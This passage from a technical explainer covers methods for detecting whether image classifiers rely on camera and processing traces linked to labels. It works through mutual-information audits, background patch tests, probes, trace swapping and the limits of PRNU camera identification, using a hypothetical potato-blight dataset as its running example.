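The third premise has the best support. In the photoacoustic and ImageNet experiments, little changed except the association, and the models relied more on the trace as it grew stronger. The first premise holds clearly for JPEG compression but less clearly for processing inside a camera, which Jackson and colleagues identified only by elimination. Whether the second holds depends on how the files were processed, since classifiers that are nearly perfect on original photographs can fail on recompressed ones. The fourth concerns a trained model, so an audit of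 the data alone can't show whether it holds.

### Scoring attributes by utility and detectability

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* introduces an audit procedure called G-AUDIT. It requires a table of attributes, such as the year, the clinic or the patient's age, in addition to the images and labels. Each attribute A receives two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label Y:

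MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. Mutual information is then 1 bit if the attribute always determines the label and 0 if the two are unrelated. The researchers rescale it and correct for chance, because an attribute with many categories will share some information with the label by luck.

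Detectability is the mutual information between the recorded attribute and a network's predictions of it from the images. The dataset is divided into several parts, and the attribute in each part is predicted by a network trained on the others. Neither score requires a model for the actual task, such as finding cancer.

### When to hold the label fixed

A network can sometimes predict an attribute that has left no trace in the image. Suppose the potato institute's spreadsheet lists the colour of the envelope each leaf arrived in, and 80% of blighted leaves but only 20% of healthy ones came in blue envelopes. The photographs don't show the envelopes, but a network that recognises blight could still predict with 80% accuracy whether a leaf came in a blue one.

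Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this with skin photographs. They invented an attribute, left the images unchanged, and linked the attribute to malignancy with varying strength. When the link was strong enough, networks predicted the nonexistent attribute well above chance. The solution is to measure how much the predictions reveal about the attribute among images with the same label:

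CMI(A; Â | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

Here Â is the network's prediction. This conditional mutual information was indistinguishable from zero for the invented attribute. G-AUDIT goes further and trains a separate network for each label, so that differences between the labels can't help with the prediction.

The test can still detect real traces when the label is held fixed. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some images and reduced its strength step by step. The test still detected noise that the network recognised with an AUROC of only 0.71. It missed noise ten times weaker, but the network also failed to recognise that noise, with an AUROC of 0.53.

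This correction is appropriate when the condition determines what the image looks like, as blight does. It can mislead when the label depends on both the image and the attribute, because the label is then a common effect of the two, called a collider. Suppose that injury and infection are unrelated, that each affects half of a group of patients, and that the patients who die are those with at least one of them. Holding death fixed creates a link between injury and infection, because among the patients who died, everyone without an injury had an infection, compared with half of those with an injury.

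The same can happen when people assign labels by looking at the pictures but also take the source into account. An auditor who conditioned on the label would then find a link between source and image even if the source left no trace in the image. G-AUDIT therefore does not condition on the label in such cases. In three text datasets where the direction of cause and effect was unclear, it gave similar results with and without conditioning.

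### Year and image size in skin photographs

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 for predicting the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
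| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

Year and image size had the highest scores on both measures, ahead of age, sex and skin colour. They probably matter because they indicate the camera or clinic. The network received all pictures at 224 × 224 pixels, so its information about the original size must have come from something else in the image.

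The last column shows why an ordinary accuracy score can give the wrong ranking. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases found). The F1 scores here are averaged over the categories. Sex has a higher F1 than image width, but it has only two common values, so even guessing gives a fairly high score. Mutual information corrects for this, and by that measure width is far easier to detect than sex.

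All the utilities look tiny, so the researchers estimated how much damage links of this strength could do. They stamped an artificial mark on images so that it matched the label, then reversed the mark in some randomly chosen images to weaken the link. They trained a model on these images and tested it twice, once with the same link between mark and label and once with every mark contradicting the label. When the mark had the same utility as year and image size, AUROC was about 0.2 lower in the second test.

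That is plausible, because mutual information is low even for moderate links. In a balanced dataset, an attribute with two equally common values and a utility of 0.05 matches the label in about 63% of images, which corresponds to a phi coefficient of 0.26. In the photoacoustic study, networks already seemed biased at a coefficient of 0.25. But the drop of 0.2 is only an approximate upper bound, because it depends on the network and the artificial mark.

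Pavlak and colleagues tested whether the two scores predict harm. In one experiment, they compressed 1,000 skin photographs at JPEG quality 30, choosing malignant cases more often than benign ones. As the link between compression and malignancy grew stronger, the AUROC in the worst-case test fell below 0.5. Across 36 combinations of artificial traces and links, the screening test detected the trace in 32. The four it missed all used JPEG quality 90, which also had almost no effect on the cancer model. Among traces with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in performance (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80).

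Among the real attributes screened in HAM10000, a collection of skin photographs from two sites, the source of the data was more detectable and more closely linked to malignancy than skin colour, rulers or ink markings in the picture.

Both methods examine attributes one at a time, so they can miss combinations. Suppose camera A photographed blighted leaves in spring and healthy ones in autumn, while camera B did the reverse. Neither camera nor season alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. The ISIC audit also left out images with any missing attribute. If one clinic kept poorer records, the exclusion would remove many of its images and might hide a link between clinic and label. Neither method can assess a source that nobody recorded.

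### Classifying patches of background

A simpler test, which needs no records, is to cut a small patch from the background of every image, give it the image's label, and train a classifier on the patches. If the patches don't show the subject, accuracy above chance means that something else differs between the classes.

In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance of Face Recognition Methods*, Shamir (2008) ran this test on face recognition datasets. On JAFFE, which shows ten people against a blank background, a classifier identified the person from a strip of background 94% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Dhar and Shamir (2021) repeated the test with neural networks in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy of deep convolutional neural networks*. According to Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural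 Networks Using Image Transforms*, 20 × 20 pixel patches gave 87.8% accuracy on Yale Faces B, compared with 3.6% by chance. On Kvasir, which has eight classes of endoscopy images, they gave 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

These results show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model trained on whole images uses it. Shamir suggested correcting the accuracy C of a face recogniser by subtracting the amount by which background accuracy B exceeds chance:

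P = C − (B − 1/N)

where N is the number of people. For a method that recognises 95% of the faces in JAFFE, P would be 0.95 − (0.94 − 0.10), or only 11%. But the method may have looked at nothing except the faces. The formula treats every face that the background could also have identified as a face the method did not recognise.

The chance level also needs to be chosen carefully. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer*, tested patches from 13 cancer datasets and report accuracies of up to 93%, against an assumed chance level of 50%. On one skin dataset, four different networks all scored 93.42% on patches from all four corners. This would be expected if every network gave every patch the more common label.

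Okonoda and colleagues also trained networks on equal numbers of images per class, but apparently did not balance the test images. On corner patches of bowel tissue, one network had 81.36% accuracy, 81.36% precision and 100% recall. (The table seems to have these columns under the wrong headings.) A network that labels every patch cancerous would get these figures if 81.36% of the test patches were cancerous. The other networks were at most about 1.5 percentage points better. Some datasets may still contain a real background cue, but these accuracies are weak evidence for one. Reporting AUROC or the average of the per-class accuracies would have avoided the problem.

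### Lighting and scenery as explanations

A patch test can succeed even when the cue does not come from the camera. According to Shamir, objects are visible behind the faces in Yale B, although the background appears to be the same for everyone. If each person sat for a separate session, a slight change in camera position or lighting could identify the person. In ORL, another face dataset, most of the patches showed some clothing.

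The camera is an even less likely explanation when one camera took all the pictures. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, suggest that small changes in lighting or sensor temperature between sessions could separate the classes. In NEC Animals, a collection of objects photographed under controlled conditions, a classifier using only patches from the bottom right corner identified the object 33.7% of the time, against 1.7% for guessing. With larger background areas of 200 × 200 pixels, accuracy rose to 45.5%.

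Most of Model and Shamir's other tests used patches from the centre of the image, which often show part of the object. To find out whether the classifier recognised objects from these patches, they trained it to separate cars from animals in one dataset and tested it on another. Accuracy was 63% to 73% within a dataset but 48% to 52% between datasets, close to the 50% that guessing gives. The patches evidently contained no cue to the object that was useful across datasets. They could still have contained scenery that was consistent within a dataset, such as the kind of road its cars stood on.

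An auditor can narrow down the cause. If the average colour and brightness of each patch predict the label as well as the whole patch does, lighting is a sufficient explanation. If noise residuals still predict the label after the auditor matches patches for brightness and texture, a processing trace becomes more likely. Holding whole sessions out of training helps show whether the cue is specific to one session or shared across the source.

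*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) reports an experiment that helps with the first question. Randomly shuffling all the pixels in an image destroys compression grids, demosaicing patterns and objects, but keeps the overall mix of colours. Networks trained on shuffled pictures from seven classes in the Natural Images collection were right 40.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Colour and brightness alone were therefore a strong cue to the class, though this cue may be legitimate, since flowers and aeroplanes differ in colour.

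### Transforming whole images

Some images have no irrelevant background, such as an X-ray that fills the frame or a tissue slide in which every part may matter. For collections of such images, Erukude, Joshi and Shamir propose transforming the whole images and retraining the network. They tried a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median value in its neighborhood, and a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse structure and fine detail. If accuracy stays the same or rises, they treat it as a sign of an acquisition cue, because they assume such cues survive the transform better than the subject does.

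| Collection | Original | Wavelet | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (web photographs) | 59% | 50% | 55% |
| Natural Images | 85% | 72.8% | 81.6% |
| CT scans | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 80% | 70% |

The pattern fits the proposal, since accuracy fell for the two collections of varied photographs and held up for the three that the researchers considered biased. But COIL-20 may be so easy that the network still recognises every object after the transform. Erukude's thesis, which describes the same experiments, lists only 90 test images for Yale Faces, so the rise from 70% to 80% amounts to nine images. The thesis also reports that accuracy on background patches of Yale Faces fell from 17.7% to 16% after the wavelet transform, although the transform should have made a hidden background cue easier to use.

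A more basic problem is that a median filter removes fine noise, including much of the PRNU and demosaicing traces. A network that relied entirely on those traces would lose accuracy after filtering, so the test would miss the bias. Erukude and colleagues warn that a negative result does not rule out bias. The method is much less effective at finding camera traces than measuring them directly.

### Naming the dataset an image came from

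When a developer merges several collections, another test is to train a network to identify which collection each image came from, then test it on new images. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) made this test well known. Liu and He repeated it in 2024 and found that modern networks could still tell large, varied collections apart. The pneumonia study applied the same test to X-rays, using a classifier that identified the hospital each came from.

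A classifier that predicts which collection an image came from may be relying on differences in subject, composition or processing, and its accuracy does not show which. Accuracy measures only how detectable the origin is, so high accuracy is a warning sign only when the collections contain different proportions of each class, as the early COVID-19 datasets did.

### A forensic audit step by step

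The procedure below combines steps published by different researchers. None of the studies described here tested the whole sequence, so its overall error rate is unknown.

1. **Read the headers.** Before anyone converts or resizes the files, record their camera model, software, date, dimensions, quantisation tables and chroma subsampling. Folder names and upload dates can also reveal a source.
2. **Measure the pixels.** Extract noise residuals, histograms of JPEG coefficients and traces of resizing from the original files.
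3. **Form provenance groups.** Group images with matching headers, then cluster the remaining images by their traces. Where both kinds of evidence exist, check that they agree.
4. **Test the association with the label.** Count the images in each combination of group and class, and calculate mutual information and Cramér's V (or phi, for two groups and two classes). Then shuffle the labels many times to see what values chance would produce.
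5. **Test detectability.** Train a small network to predict the group from images at the size the final model will receive. If the label describes a condition that affects the image, do this separately within each class.
6. **Split by group.** Train the intended model on some groups and test it on others, and compare the result with an ordinary random split.
7. **Retrain without the link.** Train the model again on images in which group and label are unrelated.

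The third step can produce a false link. Noise residuals retain some texture from the subject, so clustering might separate spotted leaves from smooth ones, and an auditor could mistake the two groups for two cameras. The groups would then predict blight because they reflect its spots. Measuring noise only in the background reduces this risk, and if the groups match the headers, that is good evidence that they reflect real sources.

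If images arrived in batches that share a source and a label, the auditor should shuffle whole batches in the fourth step, because images within a batch are not independent. The test keeps the auditor from overrating small associations across hundreds of groups. But a strong link with a high p-value can still do harm, because a network can use an accidental link as well as one with a cause.

### A worked example

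Suppose the potato institute has 1,000 photographs of each class from two sources:

| | Blighted | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 800 | 200 |
| Source B | 200 | 800 |

The phi coefficient is (800 · 800 − 200 · 200) / 1,000², or 0.60. Uncertainty about the label is 1 bit when the source is unknown. Once the source is known, one label has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits.

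A model that uses only the source would predict blight for every picture from A. It would be right 80% of the time if the link holds (as it does in a random test split), 50% if the link vanishes, and 20% if it reverses.

If all 2,000 images are independent, shuffling the labels gives phi values with a standard deviation of about 0.022, so 0.60 can't be due to chance. If the images instead arrived in 20 batches of 100, each from one source and with one label, shuffling whole batches would produce a phi at least as far from zero as 0.60 about 2.3% of the time. In that case, there is much weaker evidence that the institute's way of collecting images favours one pairing. But a network trained on these 2,000 images can exploit the link either way.

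Errors in identifying the source usually make the link look weaker. If the forensic grouping assigns 10% of the pictures from each source to the other, regardless of class, it will place 740 blighted leaves (720 correctly and 20 wrongly) and 260 healthy ones in source A. The measured phi is then 0.48 and the measured mutual information 0.173 bits, but a network that recognises the sources without error can still use the full link. An auditor who knows the error rate can recover the true phi by dividing 0.48 by 1 − 2 · 0.1, but only if the errors are equally common in both sources and both classes.

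Splitting by group would mean training on A and testing on B. Every picture in A has the same source, so the source can't predict the label there. However, 80% of A's leaves are blighted, compared with 20% of B's, so the model may predict blight too often on B for that reason alone. Weighting both classes equally in training and comparing AUROC instead of accuracy reduces this problem.

Retraining gives a cleaner comparison. The institute could set aside 50 pictures from each of the four combinations of source and label for testing, then train two models on 600 pictures each. The first model would receive 150 pictures from each combination. The second would receive 240 blighted and 60 healthy leaves from A, and the reverse from B, which preserves the original link. Both training sets have the same size and the same share of blighted leaves, so if the second model does consistently worse on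 the balanced test set, the link between source and label is the likely reason. With only 50 test pictures per combination, the institute should repeat the comparison with several random selections before relying on a small difference.

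## Testing whether a trained model relies on a trace

The potato institute can retrain on linked and unlinked pictures to find out how its data affect a new model. That does not explain how a model already in use, perhaps one bought from a supplier, reaches its answers. A linear probe can show that such a model contains information about the source, but not that the model uses it.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise blond hair. In one training set, all but 50 of 10,000 faces belonged to blond women or to men with other hair colours. The network trained on it classified only about 21% of faces correctly in its worst combination of hair colour and gender, far below a network trained on balanced data. Probes recovered gender almost equally well from the two networks, with AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.972, so nobody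 could have told from the probe scores alone which network was biased.

A low probe score doesn't guarantee that a model ignores a trace, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. These networks represent each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and make their prediction from a separate summary token. Replacing the objects' tokens in the middle layers changed the prediction, even though probes read the count poorly there. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens, but replacing them hardly changed the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that in language models, many of the features a probe weighted most had little effect on behaviour.

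### Site information in an untrained network

A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed three copies of SwinUNETR, a network for three-dimensional medical images. One had trained on about 41,000 brain scans and one on CT scans, while the third had random weights. The probes had to identify which of six sites had produced a brain scan. Rahbar used two collections of scans with no sites in common, and corrected the accuracy for guessing:

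d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-site accuracies, and K is the number of sites. A score of 0 means chance-level accuracy, and 1 means perfect accuracy. For six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%.

| Input to the probe | Site score, ABIDE-I | Site score, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on brain scans, last stage | 0.95 | 0.87 |
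| Network trained on CT scans, last stage | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network, last stage | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, no network | 0.95 | – |

The site information therefore did not come from pretraining. Random weights mix the input values but do not necessarily destroy the differences between them, and untrained networks of two other designs also gave high scores. On ABIDE-I, no probe for age, sex or autism diagnosis scored above 0.41 at any depth.

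Sites can differ in their patients as well as their equipment. Statistically removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score, but unrecorded differences such as head movement could still contribute. Each point in the shrunken scan is almost 14 mm wide, so the probe can't have used fine noise. It probably used overall brightness, contrast or head position, since Rahbar did not align the scans to a common template.

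Rahbar recommends reporting two negative controls with every such probe, the same probe run on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input. Both are needed because their scores can differ widely. In brain-activity data from the same cohort, the raw measurements gave a site score of 0.81, but five untrained layers reduced it to 0.36. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of language models, adds a third control, a probe trained on shuffled labels, which shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find. Repeated data splits also matter. Pretraining appeared to help predict sex, age or diagnosis in five of Rahbar's 30 comparisons on a single split, but in only one when results were averaged over 50 splits.

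### Removing the site directions

If a model uses site information, deleting that information from its representation should change its output. Rahbar deleted it by iterative null-space projection. For two sites, this method trains a linear classifier with weights w to tell the sites apart, then replaces each representation z with

z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1), then w·z = 2 and z′ = (0.8, −0.6), so w·z′ = 0. The same is true for every scan, so the classifier gives them all the same score. A new classifier may find another direction that separates the sites, so the method repeats both steps. With more than two sites, it removes several directions in each round.

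This lowered the site score at the network's last stage from 0.94 to 0.066, which corresponds to about 22% balanced accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at sites not used in training rose from 58.0% to 62.6%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Rahbar also attached a decoder that labels brain structures, and measured its performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference regions divided by their combined size. Removing the site directions from the last stage alone left Dice practically unchanged, so the decoder did not depend on site information there, even though a probe could read it almost perfectly. Removing them from all five stages lowered Dice from 0.84 to 0.18, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 0.83.

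That collapse does not show that the decoder relied on the scanner. Rahbar concludes that the site directions also carry anatomy. They probably also contain much more of the variation between scans than random directions do, so removing them makes the input less like the unaltered representations the decoder was trained on.

### Exchanging the trace in a single image

Changing the trace in the input gives clearer evidence of whether the model relies on it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) recommends manipulating the cue, breaking its link with the label, and comparing the same tissue under different acquisition conditions. The most convincing test processes one original image in two ways and compares the model's predictions, because both versions start with the same scene, moment and sensor noise.

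Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, used CT scans reconstructed twice from the same raw data, once with a soft filter and once with a sharp one. Simple pixel measurements identified the filter with an AUROC of about 0.95. A nodule detector was about equally confident with either filter, but its measurements of nodule diameter differed by 0.27 mm on average. This difference moved 8 of 155 nodules across a size threshold that affects follow-up. A model can therefore depend on a trace for one output and not for another. The similar confidence is less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison included only nodules the detector found in both versions.

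A simulated exchange may misrepresent the real one. Soliman's simulated filter changed the measured diameter by about 1 mm, far more than the real filters did, but changed the fine texture only about an eighth as much as they did. Recompressing a picture from camera A with camera B's settings can also leave traces of A behind. Before interpreting a null result, an auditor should check that a source classifier attributes the altered picture to B.

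### Separating the trace from lost detail

Recompression also removes detail, so a prediction might change because the spots on a leaf are less clear. To separate this effect from reliance on the trace, researchers can test the same recompressed images on a model whose training data had no link between the trace and the label.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether models relied on visible marks and blurred backgrounds. Each artefact had accompanied one class in training. They added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to that class. They called a model reliant if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

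Suppose that heavy compression was correlated with healthy leaves in the institute's training set. Recompressing test pictures lowers the model's average blight score by 0.30, but lowers the score of a second model, trained on the same pictures with compression assigned at random, by only 0.04. The difference of 0.26 suggests that the first model uses compression as a shortcut. But training with random compression may also have made the second model less sensitive to lost detail, in which case 0.04 underestimates how much lost detail alone lowers the first model's score.

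A third model answers this objection. As Ricker and colleagues did with their AI-image detectors, the institute reverses the link in training, so that heavy compression goes with blighted leaves. Lost detail should still push the scores the same way as in the first model, but the compression trace should push them the opposite way. If the third model's score rises by 0.22, the estimates are:

- lost detail: (−0.30 + 0.22) / 2 = −0.04
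- compression trace: (−0.30 − 0.22) / 2 = −0.26

The calculation assumes that the two effects add together and that both models learned the link equally well. The institute can't retrain a supplier's model, but it can save each original with two encoder settings that remove similar amounts of detail and leave different traces.

### Capturing the same object twice

Software cannot swap some traces between images, because they depend on the lens, the sensor or secret processing. A tester can instead photograph or scan the same object with two devices, as was done for the PairCams collection. Framing, focus and lighting may still differ, so the tester can take two images with each device to measure how much predictions vary when the device stays the same. Only variation beyond that counts as a device effect.

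Tissue slides suit this test well because the tissue and stain stay the same when a laboratory rescans a slide. ScanGen, a method from Phuntsho and colleagues, aligns a model's representations of the same specimens from different scanners. In a model that predicts a cancer mutation, it reduced a measure of variation between scanners from 0.389 to 0.121, while the AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.768. Much of the earlier variation was evidently useless for the prediction.

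### Reversing the link in the test set

If no paired images exist, an auditor can test the model on combinations of source and label that were rare in training, as the photoacoustic study did. This test uses the same model but pictures of different people or objects.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) combined 2,597 NIH chest X-rays of patients without COVID-19 with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection that included both infected and uninfected patients. A classifier built on a pretrained encoder had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but misclassified 40% of the uninfected GitHub patients as infected.

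This pattern fits a source shortcut, but those patients may also have had other lung diseases that resemble COVID-19. Testing the same images on a model trained without the link between source and diagnosis would show how difficult they are. Estimates for the rare combinations also tend to be imprecise because the groups are small.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for attributes such as age, which cannot be swapped in an X-ray and may be legitimately related to disease. They trained networks with one output for the disease and another for age. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the shared layers by a factor. A positive factor made the layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one made them suppress it.

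With 25 factors and five random starts each, they obtained 125 networks. For each one they measured the error of an age probe, and how much the rates of correct and false detections varied with the patient's age, which served as the measure of unfairness. If networks that encode age less (and so have larger probe errors) are also fairer, the two measures correlate negatively, which indicates a shortcut. For fluid around the lungs, they found:

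| Training set | Age gap between sick and healthy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | approximately none | 0.12 (not significant) |

The probe error alone would have been misleading. Among networks with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training, but by 47% per decade after training with the stronger link.

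Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly. The correlation was −0.18 and not significant, so they concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, so the acne result is better read as inconclusive.

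For a device trace, an auditor would replace age with the camera and measure the difference in performance between cameras. This evidence is less direct than evidence from an exchange, because suppressing an attribute may also suppress useful features, and because the results come from a family of retrained networks rather than the one in use. The test also requires a wide range of encoding strengths.

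*Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis* (Vigneshwaran, 2025) applied a later method to an already trained Parkinson's disease classifier, using scans of 835 people from nine sites. The method removes attributes, such as site or sex, from the last layer before the output. Removing site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by only 0.004. The drop suggests that the classifier relied on site, but as with the brain decoder, removing site may also have removed signs of disease.

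### Why heat maps miss diffuse traces

Heat maps estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. They can reveal that a model relied on a hospital tag in a corner, but a compression trace covers the whole image. If a map highlights the leaf in a photo of a diseased plant, it doesn't show whether the model used the leaf's spots or the compression pattern on top of them.

Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from four methods could locate a known tag but did poorly with a blurred background. The maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it. In a study with 200 participants, people who did not know which cue to look for did not reliably reject faulty models, whichever type of explanation they received.

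Mapping how much each frequency contributes to a prediction can help when a pixel map does not. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each picture with defect-free ones. They converted the picture into DCT waves and back, which leaves the prediction unchanged but let them calculate each frequency's contribution. The pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some unexplained background. The frequency maps showed that this background contribution came mainly from fine detail. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

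Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, compares heat maps statistically. It uses the model under test (T), a model trained on balanced data (B), and one trained to predict the suspected attribute (S). OSCAR divides each map into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then measures how similar the rankings of T and S are beyond what B explains. In terms of the ordinary correlations r between the rankings, this partial correlation is

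ρ = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

If r_TS is 0.8 and the other two are 0.6, ρ is 0.44/0.64, or about 0.69. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97 for strongly biased models, and it fell as the training data became more balanced.

OSCAR requires images that line up and heat maps that reflect what the model uses. Achara and colleagues tested it on gender and sex, not on acquisition traces. The attribute cue in X-rays seemed to be spread widely, but some regions mattered more. If a compression trace were equally strong everywhere, the regions would have no stable order of importance, so OSCAR would probably miss it.

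### Reading the results together

A probe may identify the camera even though exchanging the trace does not change the model's output. The institute can then conclude that this output does not depend on that trace for pictures like those tested, provided the exchange worked and the test was large enough to detect a meaningful effect. It should repeat the test if it trains a new classifier on the same encoder, because the encoder's features still contain information about the camera.

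If the exchange changes predictions although source and label are unrelated in the training data, the model is sensitive to processing but probably hasn't learned a shortcut from those data. For example, the defect detector was trained only on defect-free pictures, so it could not have linked their processing to a class. This sensitivity can still cause serious errors. The institute should also check whether source and label are linked in the encoder's pretraining data or only within a subgroup.

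The model relies on the trace if the trace is decodable and linked to the label, swapping it moves predictions towards the class it accompanied in training, and the control models rule out lost detail as the cause. The size of the shift does not show how many errors will follow, because a score can change a lot without changing the decision. To measure errors, the institute should count the decisions that change and calculate accuracy separately for blighted and healthy leaves from each camera.

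## Where forensic identification of the source fails

The potato institute can calculate accuracy for each camera only if it knows which camera took each picture. When the records are missing, forensic measurements may provide this information, but they can also split one camera's pictures into several groups or group pictures from different cameras together.

### Shrinking, cropping and merged frames

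Croitoru and colleagues measured how PRNU matching deteriorates as pictures shrink. Using PRNU-Bench, they padded each photograph to a square, reduced it to one of three sizes, and again tried to pick the right sensor out of 76:

| Side length in pixels | Ordinary correlation | Trained comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 59.0% | 70.8% |
| 1,024 | 41.0% | 47.9% |
| 768 | 13.3% | 20.4% |

After phone photographs were reduced from 4,032 pixels wide to 768, ordinary correlation still picked the right sensor ten times as often as guessing would. The sensor's fingerprint fades gradually as the image shrinks, so a failed match on a small copy is weak evidence about which camera took it. The loss is greater in the 224 × 224 copies that many networks receive, so an auditor should measure the original files whenever they still exist.

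Cropping does less damage if the auditor knows where in the frame the crop came from. In the worked example with the ideal sensor, a true match on a patch of 256 × 256 pixels lay 45 standard deviations above chance. On a patch of 64 × 64 pixels it would lie 11 above, and on one of 32 × 32 pixels between five and six. If the position is unknown, the auditor must try about 12 million positions in a 12-megapixel frame, and the best chance match among them typically lies a little over five standard deviations above zero. The 64-pixel crop would still stand out, but the 32-pixel crop often would not. If the crop was also resized, Goljan and Fridrich (2008), in *Camera identification from cropped and scaled images*, find the scale by brute force and then refine the result.

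Some crops also carry more camera information than others. In *Reliability Map Estimation For CNN-Based Camera Model Attribution*, Güera, Yarlagadda and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict which 64 × 64 pixel patches would reveal the camera model. Very dark and overexposed patches tend to contain too little information, and in one of their examples a textured area was less reliable than the sky. Choosing reliable patches raised single-patch accuracy by more than 8%. This matters for an audit if the background differs between classes. For example, if the institute photographed healthy leaves on a white board that overexposed the picture, identification would fail mostly on healthy leaves. These errors can make the measured link between camera and disease too strong or too weak.

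In high dynamic range (HDR) mode, a phone merges several shots of a scene and may shift parts of them to make them fit. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, tracked these shifts in a Samsung picture. One corner had moved by 5 and 3 pixels and another by 5 and −3, so no single shift could align the whole picture with the fingerprint. Kirchner notes that electronic image stabilisation can also disrupt the alignment.

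An auditor may therefore mistake one phone for two when its HDR pictures fall into one group and its ordinary pictures into another. The split can still be useful, because a network may learn to recognise HDR processing.

### Recompressed pictures

PRNU identification becomes considerably less accurate at low JPEG quality, according to Chakraborty (2021), in *Effect of JPEG compression on Sensor-based Image Forensics*. Networks that recognise camera models can cope better, even without training on pictures from the right platform. Hadwiger and Riess also trained an EfficientNet on originals that they had randomly resized and recompressed. The table compares its accuracy per image with that of the networks trained on untouched originals and on Twitter's versions:

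| Test pictures | Trained on originals | Trained on randomly altered originals | Trained on Twitter versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 99.1% | 98.0% | 57.1% |
| Twitter | 9.8% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| WhatsApp | 6.8% | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| Telegram | 5.3% | 73.1% | 41.6% |
| Instagram | 5.6% | 67.5% | 41.9% |
| Facebook | 4.6% | 51.1% | 21.9% |

The network trained on altered originals identified the phone for half of the Facebook pictures, although its training data included no pictures from any of these platforms. Those pictures therefore still contained traces of the phone, but the network trained on untouched originals had learned to rely on traces that Facebook's processing destroys. If an audit tool can't identify the cameras in a recompressed collection, its training data may be the problem. An auditor who knows how the files were processed can process the reference pictures the same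 way. If the history is unknown, altering the reference pictures at random is better than guessing the platform.

### Different phones with the same pattern

Iuliani, Fontani and Piva tested whether PRNU still identifies a single device in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*. They collected over 33,000 Flickr pictures from 372 phones and 114 cameras, and compared each device's fingerprint with pictures from other people's devices of the same model. At the customary threshold, several models had no false matches at all, but others did far worse than the older cameras in the Flickr test of 2009:

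| Device and resolution | False matches |
|---|---|
| iPhone 8 Plus, 12 megapixels | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro, 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
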